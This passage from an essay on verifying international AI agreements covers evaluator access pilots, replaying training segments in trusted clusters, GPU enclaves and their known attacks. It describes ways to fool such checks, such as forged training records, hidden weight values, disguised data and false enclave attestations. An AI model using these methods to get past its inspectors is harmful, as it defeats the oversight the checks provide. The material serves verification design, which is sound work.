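The access still let METR question Anthropic's public account. In an August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Readers could learn of this disagreement even though they could not check most of the evidence.

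In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreed to pilot assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The materials available to assessors include model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These are the main inputs to a replay, but each assessor gets only what OpenAI agrees the assessor needs for its task.

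OpenAI's terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are an example of how a company can manage such access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, provides the on-site devices and decides on requests for further access. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

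In a pilot, Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain these limits publicly an essential part of the pilot.

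These terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts his offer of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but considers the promise unmet.

The evaluators' right to describe their limits resembles the chemical inspectors' duty to report how much access they received. But Anthropic could require deletions from METR's assessment, while under the convention the host can only propose deletions from the draft report, and the OPCW's staff decide whether to accept them.

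### When the inspector works for a rival

Redacting a report hides information from its readers, but not from the people who inspected the evidence. METR's staff had already seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published report. This arrangement makes sense if Anthropic trusts METR and mainly worries about other AI developers. It would not protect against an inspector from a rival government, who could memorize a page of optimizer settings.

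Anthropic and OpenAI also have protections that a treaty might not allow. They can choose their evaluators and sue any that break a confidentiality agreement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR is no real check, partly because its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Being able to revoke that authority probably makes companies more willing to share secrets, but a rival state would be unlikely to accept an inspection that the other side could end at any time.

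The 2026 arrangements are therefore some evidence that a developer will show sensitive training information to outsiders it has chosen, in a country whose courts it trusts. No leaks have been reported, but after only a few weeks that is weak evidence that none occurred. The arrangements also provide almost no evidence about what the same companies would show to inspectors from a rival state.

An AI agreement could reduce the problem by using neutral inspectors, as the convention does for challenge inspections. Under the convention, nationals of the requesting state and the host state cannot be on the inspection team. The requesting state can send an observer, but the observer sees only what the host allows.

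The developer would then have to trust the inspectorate's security as well as its staff. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models earlier in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an international body that held secrets from several frontier developers would be a far more valuable target.

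The requesting state would have to accept the inspectors' conclusion without seeing the evidence. Readers of METR's assessment are in much the same position, but a government might have to rely on the inspectors' conclusion for its national security.

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley considers a possible US-China agreement requiring each country to declare large training runs. A jointly governed technical body would compare records of chip use with other evidence and request managed access when something suggested a violation. Daley warns that each additional assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while attempts to limit the exposure leave both sides less certain. Covering a screen or closing a server hall can ease this conflict when the hidden material is irrelevant to the inspection, but it doesn't help with the weights, data and code, because the replay has to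 use them.

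## How can a replay run without the inspector seeing its inputs?

The computer that runs a replay must read the developer's files, but it can do so without showing them to anyone. In Shavit's proposed procedure, the developer loads the files into a trusted cluster, an isolated set of computers that both sides accept, and the inspector receives only the verdict.

### Shavit's procedure, step by step

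1. During training, the developer saves the full training transcript.
2. From time to time, it gives the inspector hashes of the transcript's contents.
3. The inspector chooses which segments to replay and may also pick random training examples to test for forbidden material. At this point it has only hashes.
4. The inspector enters the hashes of the chosen files into the cluster, and the developer loads the files themselves.
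5. The cluster hashes each file and checks the result against the inspector's hash.
6. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint, runs the recorded steps and measures how far its result lies from the recorded one.
7. It outputs "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.

The recorded end point has to go into the cluster along with the starting checkpoint, because hashes can't show how far apart two files are. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, the two checkpoints take up 28 TB.

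Shavit's full design also ties the record to the developer's chips. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the part of the model's weights in its memory at the time and log a hash of the copy. The developer would have to produce a training transcript that accounts for every logged piece the inspector finds, and the cluster would check that the replayed weights contain a section close enough to each piece. Without a link like this, a developer could commit to the record of a harmless run while other chips trained something else.

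A pass shows that the record is accurate, but the training it describes may still break the rules. The inspector can therefore run further programs on the files in the cluster, for example to estimate how much of the data is code for cyberattacks or to test the final model's abilities.

An isolated cluster can't easily repeat training in which the model used live tools, because a web page may have changed since the original run. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such a scheme is not enough on its own for computations that use outside tools such as the internet. The developer could save every reply the model received and load the replies into the cluster as data, but the inspector would then need some other reason to believe they were genuine.

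### What each side has to trust

The inspector has to trust that the cluster calculates correctly, since a rigged machine could print "passed" whatever the files contained. The developer has to trust that the cluster has no outside connection and no lasting storage, so that the files can't leave during the replay or stay behind afterward.

A cluster without lasting storage has to hold the files in working memory, which affects how large it must be. An NVIDIA H100 chip has 80 GB of fast memory, so 1,000 of them have 80 TB, enough for both checkpoints. They could replay the 100 steps in the example in about two and a half hours, and 29 such segments in about three days. A cluster of 100 chips would need about 25 hours for each segment. Its 8 TB of fast memory couldn't hold even one checkpoint, so the rest of the data would have to sit in the servers' slower main memory.

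Shavit suggests a way that the cluster might do less work. The inspector could ask for extra checkpoints from within a segment, which the developer would recompute in its own data center. The cluster would then only check that these checkpoints were plausible, for example that the model's errors shrank from one to the next. Nobody has shown that this would reliably expose a forged record, and Shavit leaves the idea to future research. He also suggests a separate cluster for each type of training chip, to avoid compatibility problems.

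### Where the cluster could stand and who would guard it

For a cluster away from the developer's site, Baker and colleagues split the security work according to what each side fears. The inspector's side supplies, secures and operates the machines, so it has reason to believe the verdict. The developer's side controls what leaves. It supervises the operators and their screens, checks them for storage devices at the exit, and may need to surround the room with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. It also monitors the cluster's output and would treat anything longer than the agreed verdict as a warning.

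A bribed guard could still let something out. Baker and colleagues note that developers already accept this risk in their own data centers, though those data centers don't normally contain machines supplied and operated by a rival.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, mutually verified data center instead. The parties would build, maintain and secure it together, and neither would have access to the data inside. Both would inspect the hardware before use and monitor it continuously afterward. Joint control would slow routine work. A technician replacing a broken chip could also install a transmitter or rig the verdict, so each side would want someone watching.

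Even a neutral center has to stand in some country, and the location changes the risks:

| Location | Who guards it | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's site | The developer guards the building; the inspector seals the machines and checks the seals | The files never leave the site | The developer can tamper with the machines while the inspectors are away |
| A joint center in one party's territory | Both parties, at all times | Neither party can work on the machines alone | The host government can seize the building |
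| A joint center in a third country | Both parties inside, the host's police outside | Neither party controls the territory | The host may want the secrets itself or give in to pressure from one party |

Harack and colleagues note that a state leaving an agreement might be able to seize anything on its territory. If the cluster stores nothing between replays, a state that seized it then would get only the machines. Seizing it during a replay could also give the state a checkpoint unless someone cut the power first, so the developer has good reason to load one segment at a time.

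The developer's site is the simplest place to run the replay for a national regulator, which can punish tampering under its own laws. Two rival states would probably find a third country easier to accept. Harack and colleagues suggest neutral facilities in several jurisdictions, so that a second facility can check a disputed result.

Shavit compares trusted clusters to the secured centers where the US Census Bureau lets researchers work with sensitive data. At those centers, however, one government sets the rules for both the data and the building. Harack and colleagues still list developing a realistic plan for a neutral center among the main research tasks.

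### Checking code and data that the inspector may not read

The main objection to the procedure is that inspectors have to judge code and data they have never read. They must rely on programs to detect anything suspicious, and a dishonest developer can design its files to get past those programs.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to fake the calculation, in which the training code overwrites the weights with values worked out in advance and hidden in the data. The cluster can make this harder by loading the recorded end point only after the replay has finished. In the worked example, the batches are also too small to hold the values. Even one bit for each of the trillion weights would take up 125 GB, and the 100 batches take up only 24 GB. But a cheat could hide the values in the 14 TB starting checkpoint, using the last digits of its numbers, where small changes make no practical difference.

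Disguised data is harder to catch. A developer could turn code for cyberattacks into harmless-looking text and add a routine to the training software that turns the text back into code. The replay would pass because the cluster would repeat exactly what the original chips had done. Only a separate check of the code or the data could reveal what the model had learned.

The two sides can agree on automated tests for both tricks. Baker and colleagues would make the developer divide its training code into standard parts that fit the equation

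Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

where Wᵢ is the weights at step i, gᵢ the gradient calculated at that step, and u the rule that turns gradients into an update. One part of the code makes predictions and measures the error, another calculates the gradient, and a third applies u. The cluster runs each part in isolation and passes on only the numbers that the next part should receive. It also recalculates the gradient with independent software. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting u to, say, 10,000 characters, which is too short to contain a table of answers for a large model.

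These limits make it much harder to hide a routine that copies in the result. The part that makes predictions remains the best place to hide one, so other tests can concentrate on it. If the divided code runs more slowly than the original, the developer can submit both versions and the cluster can check that they give similar results.

For the data, the tests could:

- count how often each token appears and compare the pattern with ordinary text;
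- trace a random sample of documents to public datasets or to the companies that supplied them;
- measure how well an existing language model predicts the text, since scrambled text is usually hard to predict.

None of these is conclusive. Text in an uncommon language or a new kind of AI-generated data may look suspicious when it is harmless, and a careful cheat could make disguised text look ordinary. Someone could also plant hidden messages in a public dataset before the developer used it.

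The inspector's task is easier than searching for hidden routines in general. Baker and colleagues explain that the inspector only needs to catch routines that act on the data in the replay, and can ignore any that stay dormant.

A human expert can follow up on a surprising result, which fixed tests can't do, but may remember secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Harack and colleagues describe this as a choice between two risks, because developers have reason to fear human assessors and inspectors have reason to trust automated tests less.

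An AI inspector confined to the cluster might reduce both. It could read everything, write new tests as it went and report only a verdict. The operators would then erase its memory. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so capability is less of an obstacle. Reliability is harder to establish, because a dishonest developer could fill its files with comments and documents written to mislead the AI.

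The developer would also have to let a rival's AI examine its secrets. If the developer inspected the AI and its tests first, it would know how to cheat them. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem for enclaves, the hardware-protected areas that some chips provide, and suggest that the developer approve the limits on a secret test without seeing its contents. The developer could insist, for example, that the test run the model without reading individual weights and output only "pass" or "fail". Shavit considers secret tests an important advantage for the inspector because the developer has to commit to its record before knowing how anyone will check it. The International Atomic Energy Agency also keeps some of its detection methods secret.

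Commitments also allow inspectors to return to old records with better tools. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely for later analysis, which could deter a developer whose disguise would pass today's tests but might fail those available in a few years. In the worked example, the full training data takes up about 120 TB, which is cheap enough to keep. Checkpoints saved every 100 steps would take up 70,000 TB, and the developer would want to delete most of them soon after the inspection. Later inspectors could then re-examine the code and data but replay few segments. They might also discover a violation only after the developer had used the forbidden model for years.

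### Working through a failed replay

Suppose 28 of 29 segments pass and one fails. Its error is 0.09, above the agreed tolerance of 0.05, on the scale introduced earlier, where 1 means a gap as large as the segment's whole movement. The inspector sees only the word "failed" and can't tell whether the cause was ordinary rounding, a faulty chip, a setting the developer forgot to save or a forged record.

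The cheapest response is to repeat the segment several times on different chips in the cluster. The results point to different explanations:

- If most of the repeats pass, a fault probably spoiled the first attempt.
- If the repeats differ from each other about as much as they differ from the record, rounding can explain the failure and the tolerance is too strict for this segment.
- If the repeats agree closely with each other but not with the record, the problem probably lies in the record or in the files the developer supplied.

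The cluster has to compare the repeats with each other to tell these three cases apart, but it can report the answer by naming the case.

The last result does not prove a lie, because a chip may have failed during the original training. Baker and colleagues cite two studies in which temporary memory errors, such as those caused by cosmic rays, occurred at most about 30 times per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, the example's whole run of 12.5 million chip-hours would produce fewer than one such error on average. The real number would be higher, since each chip contains several memory devices and the figure excludes manufacturing defects. Even so, a developer that blames cosmic rays for several failures in a small sample is probably wrong or lying.

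Rounding would be a weaker excuse for a mismatch if the original run were exactly repeatable. Most of the fixes Baker and colleagues describe are for running a finished model and may not suit training, but they mention that Google trained its first Gemini model on what it called "fully deterministic" infrastructure. On many other systems, making training exactly repeatable would slow it somewhat.

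Replaying more segments would show whether the failure was part of a pattern. If the developer had faked a tenth of the run, replaying another 29 random segments would probably expose a second failure. But further passes wouldn't clear the developer. Baker and colleagues describe a forgery that presents parts of different training runs as a single run. Every segment is genuine except those where two runs meet, so the inspector might find only one failure among many passes.

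The size of the error would help identify its cause. Where two unrelated runs meet, the recorded checkpoints belong to different models, and the gap between them would normally be far larger than the change in weights during the segment. An error of 0.09 looks more like a small fault or a missing setting. But the inspector can learn the size of the error only if the cluster reveals more than pass or fail.

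### Revealing more, one step at a time

Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses to unclear findings of any kind. Applied to a replay, they would look roughly like this:

1. The developer explains the failure to a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. The inspector replays more segments near the failure and from other parts of the run.
3. The cluster reports a few more facts, such as the size of the error and which layer of the model differs most.
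4. The developer's own engineers read the relevant code and answer agreed questions.
5. The inspector reads the code.

If the suspected violation is dangerous enough, the inspector could also demand that the developer turn off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation.

The early steps reveal little to the inspector, although the second step brings more of the developer's secrets into the cluster. At the third step, naming one of 128 layers takes only seven bits, but a longer report would be riskier. Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes could be enough to leak algorithms, so limiting how much data leaves the cluster protects the weights much better than the methods.

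The fourth step could use a procedure that Baker and colleagues designed for whistleblowers. An employee reads the code on a guarded computer while representatives of both sides stay where they can't see the screen. The inspector takes a hash of the file to confirm that it is the code the developer committed to. The employee can then say whether it matches the code they work with. This procedure keeps the inspector from reading the code, but an employee loyal to the developer may lie.

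At the fifth step, the agreement could limit the damage by letting the inspector see only the code connected with the failure, but this would leave the rest unchecked.

### When a failure becomes a pretext

An inspector that wants the developer's secrets has a reason to want replays to fail, and under some arrangements it could make them fail. If it supplies and operates the machines, as Baker and colleagues suggest, it could rig the replay of a segment whose code it wants to see. It could also demand a tolerance so strict that honest runs often fail. If each honest segment has a 1 percent chance of failing, an inspection of 29 segments has about a 25 percent chance of at least one failure. If the chance per segment is 0.1 percent, that falls to about 3 percent.

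Shavit says that a developer's refusal to comply with verification would itself indicate guilt, as it does in a financial audit. This rule stops a cheating developer from ending an investigation by refusing to cooperate, but it also lets a dishonest inspector use a false alarm to demand the developer's code.

The safest protection is to require a second failure, on machines the inspector doesn't operate, before the developer reveals anything more. One of the additional neutral centers that Harack and colleagues propose could run this test. The agreement could also specify in advance what result justifies each step, which questions the inspector may ask and who must approve them. A test run on a public model with a known result would show whether the cluster had broken down, but not whether the inspector had rigged it to fail one chosen segment.

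A developer could abuse these protections too, by committing many small violations and blaming each on a malfunction. Baker and colleagues suggest deterring this with partial penalties for ambiguous cases. Such penalties would be fair only if honest failures were very rare. At a 1 percent failure rate, with 29 segments inspected each month, an honest developer would have to explain three or four failures a year.

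## Can GPU enclaves keep the secrets during a replay?

Guards, seals and the lack of an outside connection keep the developer's files inside a trusted cluster. An enclave, which is a protected area of a computer, moves some of that protection into the chip. Its contents should stay unreadable even to the person who owns the machine and controls its operating system. Large cloud companies already rent out computers with enclaves, so a replay could use existing equipment.

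### How an enclave works

On an ordinary server, whoever runs the operating system can read everything in memory. A processor with an enclave encrypts the enclave's data before writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. The processor creates the encryption key and never gives it to the operating system, so an operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Intel sells this feature as SGX and TDX, and AMD sells it as SEV.

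GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI training, have a similar mode, which NVIDIA calls Confidential Computing. It extends the protected area from the processor to the GPU and encrypts the data passing between them.

Encryption alone doesn't tell a distant user what the machine is running. An operator could promise an enclave and provide an ordinary server. Attestation addresses this with a signing key inside the chip. NVIDIA fuses such a key into each GPU at the factory and never exposes it to software, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. On request, the chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the statement as

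σ = Signₛₖ(Hash(code), nonce)

where sk is the secret signing key and the nonce is a random number that the user picks for each request, which prevents the operator from sending an old statement again. The user checks the signature with a matching public key and compares the hash with that of the software they expect.

The owner of secret files can send them to the machine encrypted and have a key server release the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard that would attach such conditions to model weights, so that they could be decrypted only on approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips.

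The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. An enclave removes the operator and the operating system from it, but the processor, the GPU, their built-in software, the attestation service and the program inside the enclave remain.

### A replay from attestation to verdict

No company sells a replay service of this kind, but the existing parts would fit together roughly as follows:

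1. The developer and the inspector agree on a checking program, which both can read, and each calculates its hash.
2. The developer encrypts the replay inputs and the recorded end point, copies them to the machine and keeps the decryption key.
3. The machine starts the checking program in an enclave. The program creates a new pair of keys for signing the verdict.
4. Each side sends a nonce. The processor signs a statement containing the program's hash and the new public key, and every GPU signs a statement about its own identity and settings.
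5. Both sides check the statements. If they are correct, the developer sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The program decrypts the files, then checks their hashes and replays the segment as a trusted cluster would.
7. It signs the verdict together with the commitments, the segment number and the inspector's nonce. The inspector checks the signature with the public key from step 4.

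Both sides can read the checking program because it contains none of the developer's methods. The training code is secret and arrives encrypted with the other files. Attestation therefore assures the inspector that the agreed checking program is running, but not that the training code is free of hidden routines, so the inspector would still need automated tests for them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a similar arrangement for testing a rival's finished model. Only code that both sides have approved would run, and neither side would see the other's data. The program's output also needs limits because, as Duddu and He point out, a language model inside an enclave can still reveal its inputs in its answers. A pass-or-fail verdict can reveal far less this way, although verdicts and equipment can leak information in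 other ways.

### What the hardware supported in late 2026

The confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 at first protected only one GPU at a time. That ruled out large models, such as the one in the worked example, which has a 14 TB checkpoint. NVIDIA has since extended protection to servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. Its newer B200 and B300 servers also protect eight GPUs together, and they encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every connection inside.

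A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight of them hold about 1.5 TB, roughly a tenth of the example checkpoint. Split across 72 GPUs, the checkpoint would need about 195 GB on each, slightly more than a B200 holds. The new rack is therefore the first NVIDIA enclave that could plausibly hold the whole model during a replay.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured what the protection costs. They work at the company Confidential.ai. They ran the same jobs on one machine with eight B200s, with the confidential mode on and off. For training, they found:

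| Model | Time per step, mode off | Time per step, mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, divided into experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

All the extra time came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. Running a finished model needs less of this traffic, and the performance loss was only 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software. NVIDIA's own tests of a finished model on the B300 found losses of 1 to 7.5 percent.

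A 13 percent slowdown would be acceptable in a replay. It would add about 20 minutes to the two-and-a-half-hour replay in the earlier example, and the developer could do the original training at full speed without an enclave. The number of GPUs matters much more. In the 16-bit test, each GPU performed about 550 trillion operations per second with the mode on. At that rate, a rack of 72 would need about 25 hours to replay 100 steps of the example run and a month to replay 29 such segments. Rubin chips should be faster, but Asad and Grunseid tested only one eight-GPU machine, so any estimate of how much encryption would slow a whole rack is a guess.

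Several machines could share the work, but current enclaves handle this poorly. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. The encrypted path between a CPU and each GPU carries only about 10 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow training across machines. They expect a new standard called TDISP to allow direct transfers, but it needs hardware and software that their system didn't have.

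A developer could reduce traffic between machines by dividing the calculation differently, but that would change the order in which the GPUs add numbers. The results of an honest replay might then differ more from the record. A mismatch would also be harder to explain, because the confidential mode disables the tools that engineers use to time and trace GPU programs. NVIDIA disables them since they could leak protected data.

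In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a verification workshop for over 100 researchers and engineers. Its report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. This assessment may be too pessimistic for replays of a few steps on the new racks, but it still seems right for an entire frontier training run.

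### AFTUNE: checking a few layers at a time

Some developers train on chips that have no enclave. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, avoids this problem by letting the provider train on ordinary GPUs and re-checking pieces of the run in an enclave on the server's main processor. The pieces had to be small because the enclave used for testing had only 16 GB of memory.

Each layer of a neural network receives numbers called activations from the layer below and passes new ones up. During training, gradients travel back down. AFTUNE divides the run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few neighboring layers for a few consecutive steps. For every block, the provider saves the activations and gradients that cross its edges, along with the weights and optimizer state at its start and end. The provider sends the customer hashes of all this data. The enclave can then recompute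 one block without loading the rest of the model.

Neighboring blocks share their edges, so a block the provider fabricates will contradict the blocks around it unless the provider falsifies those too. The chain of blocks eventually reaches the starting weights and the training data, whose hashes the customer already has.

The customer chooses which blocks to check, preferably after training ends. If the checks start earlier, a dishonest provider can watch when the enclave runs and work out which parts of the model the customer tends to examine.

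The tests covered two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and two image models. For every 2,048 training examples:

- Recording slowed the language models by 11 to 36 percent and the image models by 25 to 83 percent. Larger blocks cost less.
- The language models' records took up between 131 and 304 GB.
- The enclave needed between 21 and 122 seconds to check one block of a language model.

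By comparison, training the smallest image model entirely inside the processor's enclave took 211 seconds instead of 7. The AFTUNE figures are for training with a simple optimizer that keeps no running averages. With AdamW, the slowdown for Llama rose from 21 to 33 percent, and the time to check a block rose from 48 to 83 seconds.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheating touches:

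P ≈ 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

where π is the share of blocks that the customer checks and k is the number of false ones. For Llama, checking 5 percent of the blocks would catch a provider who skipped half the training steps 99 percent of the time. Planting bad examples in a tenth of the data is harder to detect. Checking a random 20 percent of all blocks would expose it only 36 percent of the time, but checking 10 percent of the blocks that receive the data directly would raise the chance to 98 percent. If the provider secretly alters a tenth of the weights at a single step, it may touch just one block, and the customer would have to check half of them for an even chance of finding it.

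These checks would be less useful to a treaty inspector than to a customer, because the customer supplies the training data and can recognize a substitution, while the inspector has only the developer's commitment.

The results on the tolerance are more encouraging. Planting a hidden behavior in the weights required changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between the GPU and the enclave. Short blocks help keep those differences small, because errors can grow for only 4 to 16 steps.

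AFTUNE also puts less of the model at risk in each check than an ordinary replay, which needs a complete checkpoint. With a block of four layers, someone who broke into the enclave during one check would get only an eighth of Llama's 32 layers. The protection weakens as the inspector checks more blocks, because eight blocks with no layers in common would cover every layer.

This would be difficult to scale up to a frontier model. Suppose the trillion-parameter model has 128 layers and passes 16,000 activations per token from one layer to the next. At 60 million tokens per step and two bytes per number, the activations and gradients at one edge take up 3.8 TB. Dividing the model into blocks of four layers gives 33 edges, counting both ends, so each training step would produce about 127 TB, more than the example's entire training dataset. The developer could store only the hashes and recreate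 the numbers for the chosen blocks later, but AFTUNE permits this only when the training is exactly repeatable. The enclave would also have to be much larger, because one layer's share of the checkpoint would be about 109 GB.

### Physical attacks on server enclaves

*Trusting What You Cannot See* does not cover attacks on the enclave itself. In autumn 2025, researchers published several such attacks that worked on widely used servers. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, an American and a European team independently developed two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, which reach encrypted data in memory protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. Both attacks applied to servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

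The TEE.fail attack followed in October and worked on current servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could carry it out with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

The researchers took a machine that Intel's system rated as trusted and fully up to date, and extracted a secret key that Intel's attestation depends on. With that key, they could sign false attestations for software running with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU programs outside any enclave, and could present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual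 machine.

A software update would not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated an update cannot change how these processors encrypt memory, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures because SEV is not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope.

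Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects this defense, saying that physical access is "exactly the threat model" enclaves are supposed to address. Chuang and colleagues are more sympathetic to the chipmakers. They explain that server enclaves were meant for data centers whose operator keeps intruders away from the machines, but that many users now rely on them because they don't trust the operator. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company can probably accept the chipmakers' assumption, but the two parties to a replay can't, because the operator may be one of the suspected attackers.

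### Why it matters who holds the machine

If the developer holds the machine, the developer's files never leave its building, and a broken enclave gives the inspector no new way to read them. The inspector bears the risk instead, because a developer with a stolen attestation key could sign "passed" for a replay that never happened.

If the inspector holds the machine, a broken enclave could let it take the developer's checkpoint, data and code. The inspector could start an unprotected program, present a false statement that the agreed checker was running in an enclave, and wait for the developer to send the decryption key. It could still report an honest verdict, and the developer might never find out about the theft because the false statement would carry a valid signature.

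The deterrence that Cankaya relies on works poorly here, because the chance of detection may be close to zero. An attacker could also easily rehearse the attack in secret, since anyone can buy identical servers.

NVIDIA now offers Confidential Bare-Metal for developers who place their models on other people's machines. According to NVIDIA, the AI company controls and verifies dedicated servers itself and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. This would suit a replay at the inspector's site, provided that the inspector attacked only through software. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that enclaves generally offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and need enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering.

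Chuang and colleagues describe another remedy, which some users have begun to adopt. The owner of the secrets keeps a list of individual processors known to be in secure locations and sends decryption keys only to those. For a replay, the two sides could list every processor in the room and watch them continuously. They would also need to know that neither side had been alone with the machines beforehand, because a key extracted from a processor before installation would still work afterward. They could buy the servers together, picking them at random from a supplier's stock.

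By then, the parties would have built most of a trusted cluster. An enclave inside it would still add a second barrier, for example against a bribed technician who could copy a disk but had no time to open a server unobserved. But it would no longer save much of the cost of guarding the building.

### Depending on the manufacturer's keys

Attestation works only if both sides trust the company that made the chip. Duddu and He explicitly assume that every party trusts the manufacturer and accepts any statement signed with its attestation key. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and NVIDIA runs its own online service for checking its GPUs' signed statements.

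A Chinese inspector would therefore have to believe that no American agency had persuaded or ordered one of these companies to approve a false key. Locking each GPU's key inside the chip doesn't rule this out, because the manufacturer also decides which keys count as genuine and could certify one it had created outside any chip. An American inspector would have the same objection to a Chinese chip. The manufacturer's government might also order it to stop checking statements from the other country, which would halt the inspections without anyone breaking an enclave.

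The parties could ask to examine the chips, but that would be difficult with current products. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with relying on features inside AI chips. They call for openly published and heavily vetted designs for these features, which chipmakers would then have to adopt in their leading products. Inspectors would also need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm it matches the published design, which Baker and colleagues consider an unsolved research problem. Even if all this succeeded, states might have to replace chips already in use.

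### Which parties could rely on enclaves

Enclaves work best between parties who already accept the same manufacturer and the same courts. Apple and Google compete in phones, yet Apple is using NVIDIA's enclaves on Google's cloud to protect its customers' AI requests, as NVIDIA describes. Google has physical control of the machines, but it would risk lawsuits and the trust of its other cloud customers if it attacked them. Replays between companies could work on similar terms:

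| Parties | Could they rely on enclaves? |
|---|---|
| A developer and a business customer | Yes, in most cases, if a reputable cloud company holds the machines |
| A developer and its national regulator | Probably, if the regulator seals machines at the developer's site and can punish tampering |
| Two allied states | Perhaps, with listed processors, joint guards and a manufacturer that both accept |
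| Two rival states | No, except as an extra barrier inside a trusted cluster |

If the replay ran at the developer's own site, a regulator would mainly worry about false verdicts, but it could question employees, seize the server and repeat a suspicious replay elsewhere. An allied government has fewer of these powers, and allies sometimes spy on each other's companies.

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could withstand attacks by well-resourced states, and the attacks of 2025 cost far less than such states can spend. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestation alone is unlikely to be enough when a hostile state controls the data center. Rival states would have to guard the machines together or use a design that doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips.

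## What if neither side trusts the other's chips?

Researchers in nuclear arms control ran into this problem decades ago. Inspectors who oversee the dismantling of a warhead want to confirm that the container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. They could check with a radiation detector, because the plutonium or uranium inside gives off gamma rays and neutrons. But a full recording of that radiation would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the host can't let the inspectors see it.

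The proposed solution for warhead inspections is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement, analyzes it internally and shows only a green light for a warhead or a red light for anything else. The inspectors worry that the host has rigged the device to turn green for a dummy, while the host worries that the inspectors have rigged it to store or transmit the measurement. Both sides would have the same worries about a computer that replays part of a training run and outputs only "pass" or "fail".

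### How far nuclear researchers got

The two sides can start by designing the device together, so that both have read every circuit diagram and line of code. Simple parts make this easier. Cankaya describes two systems of this kind. CIVET runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough to inspect completely, and gives the inspectors only a go or no-go answer. TRIS uses custom hardware for a single operation, analyzing a compressed radiation spectrum.

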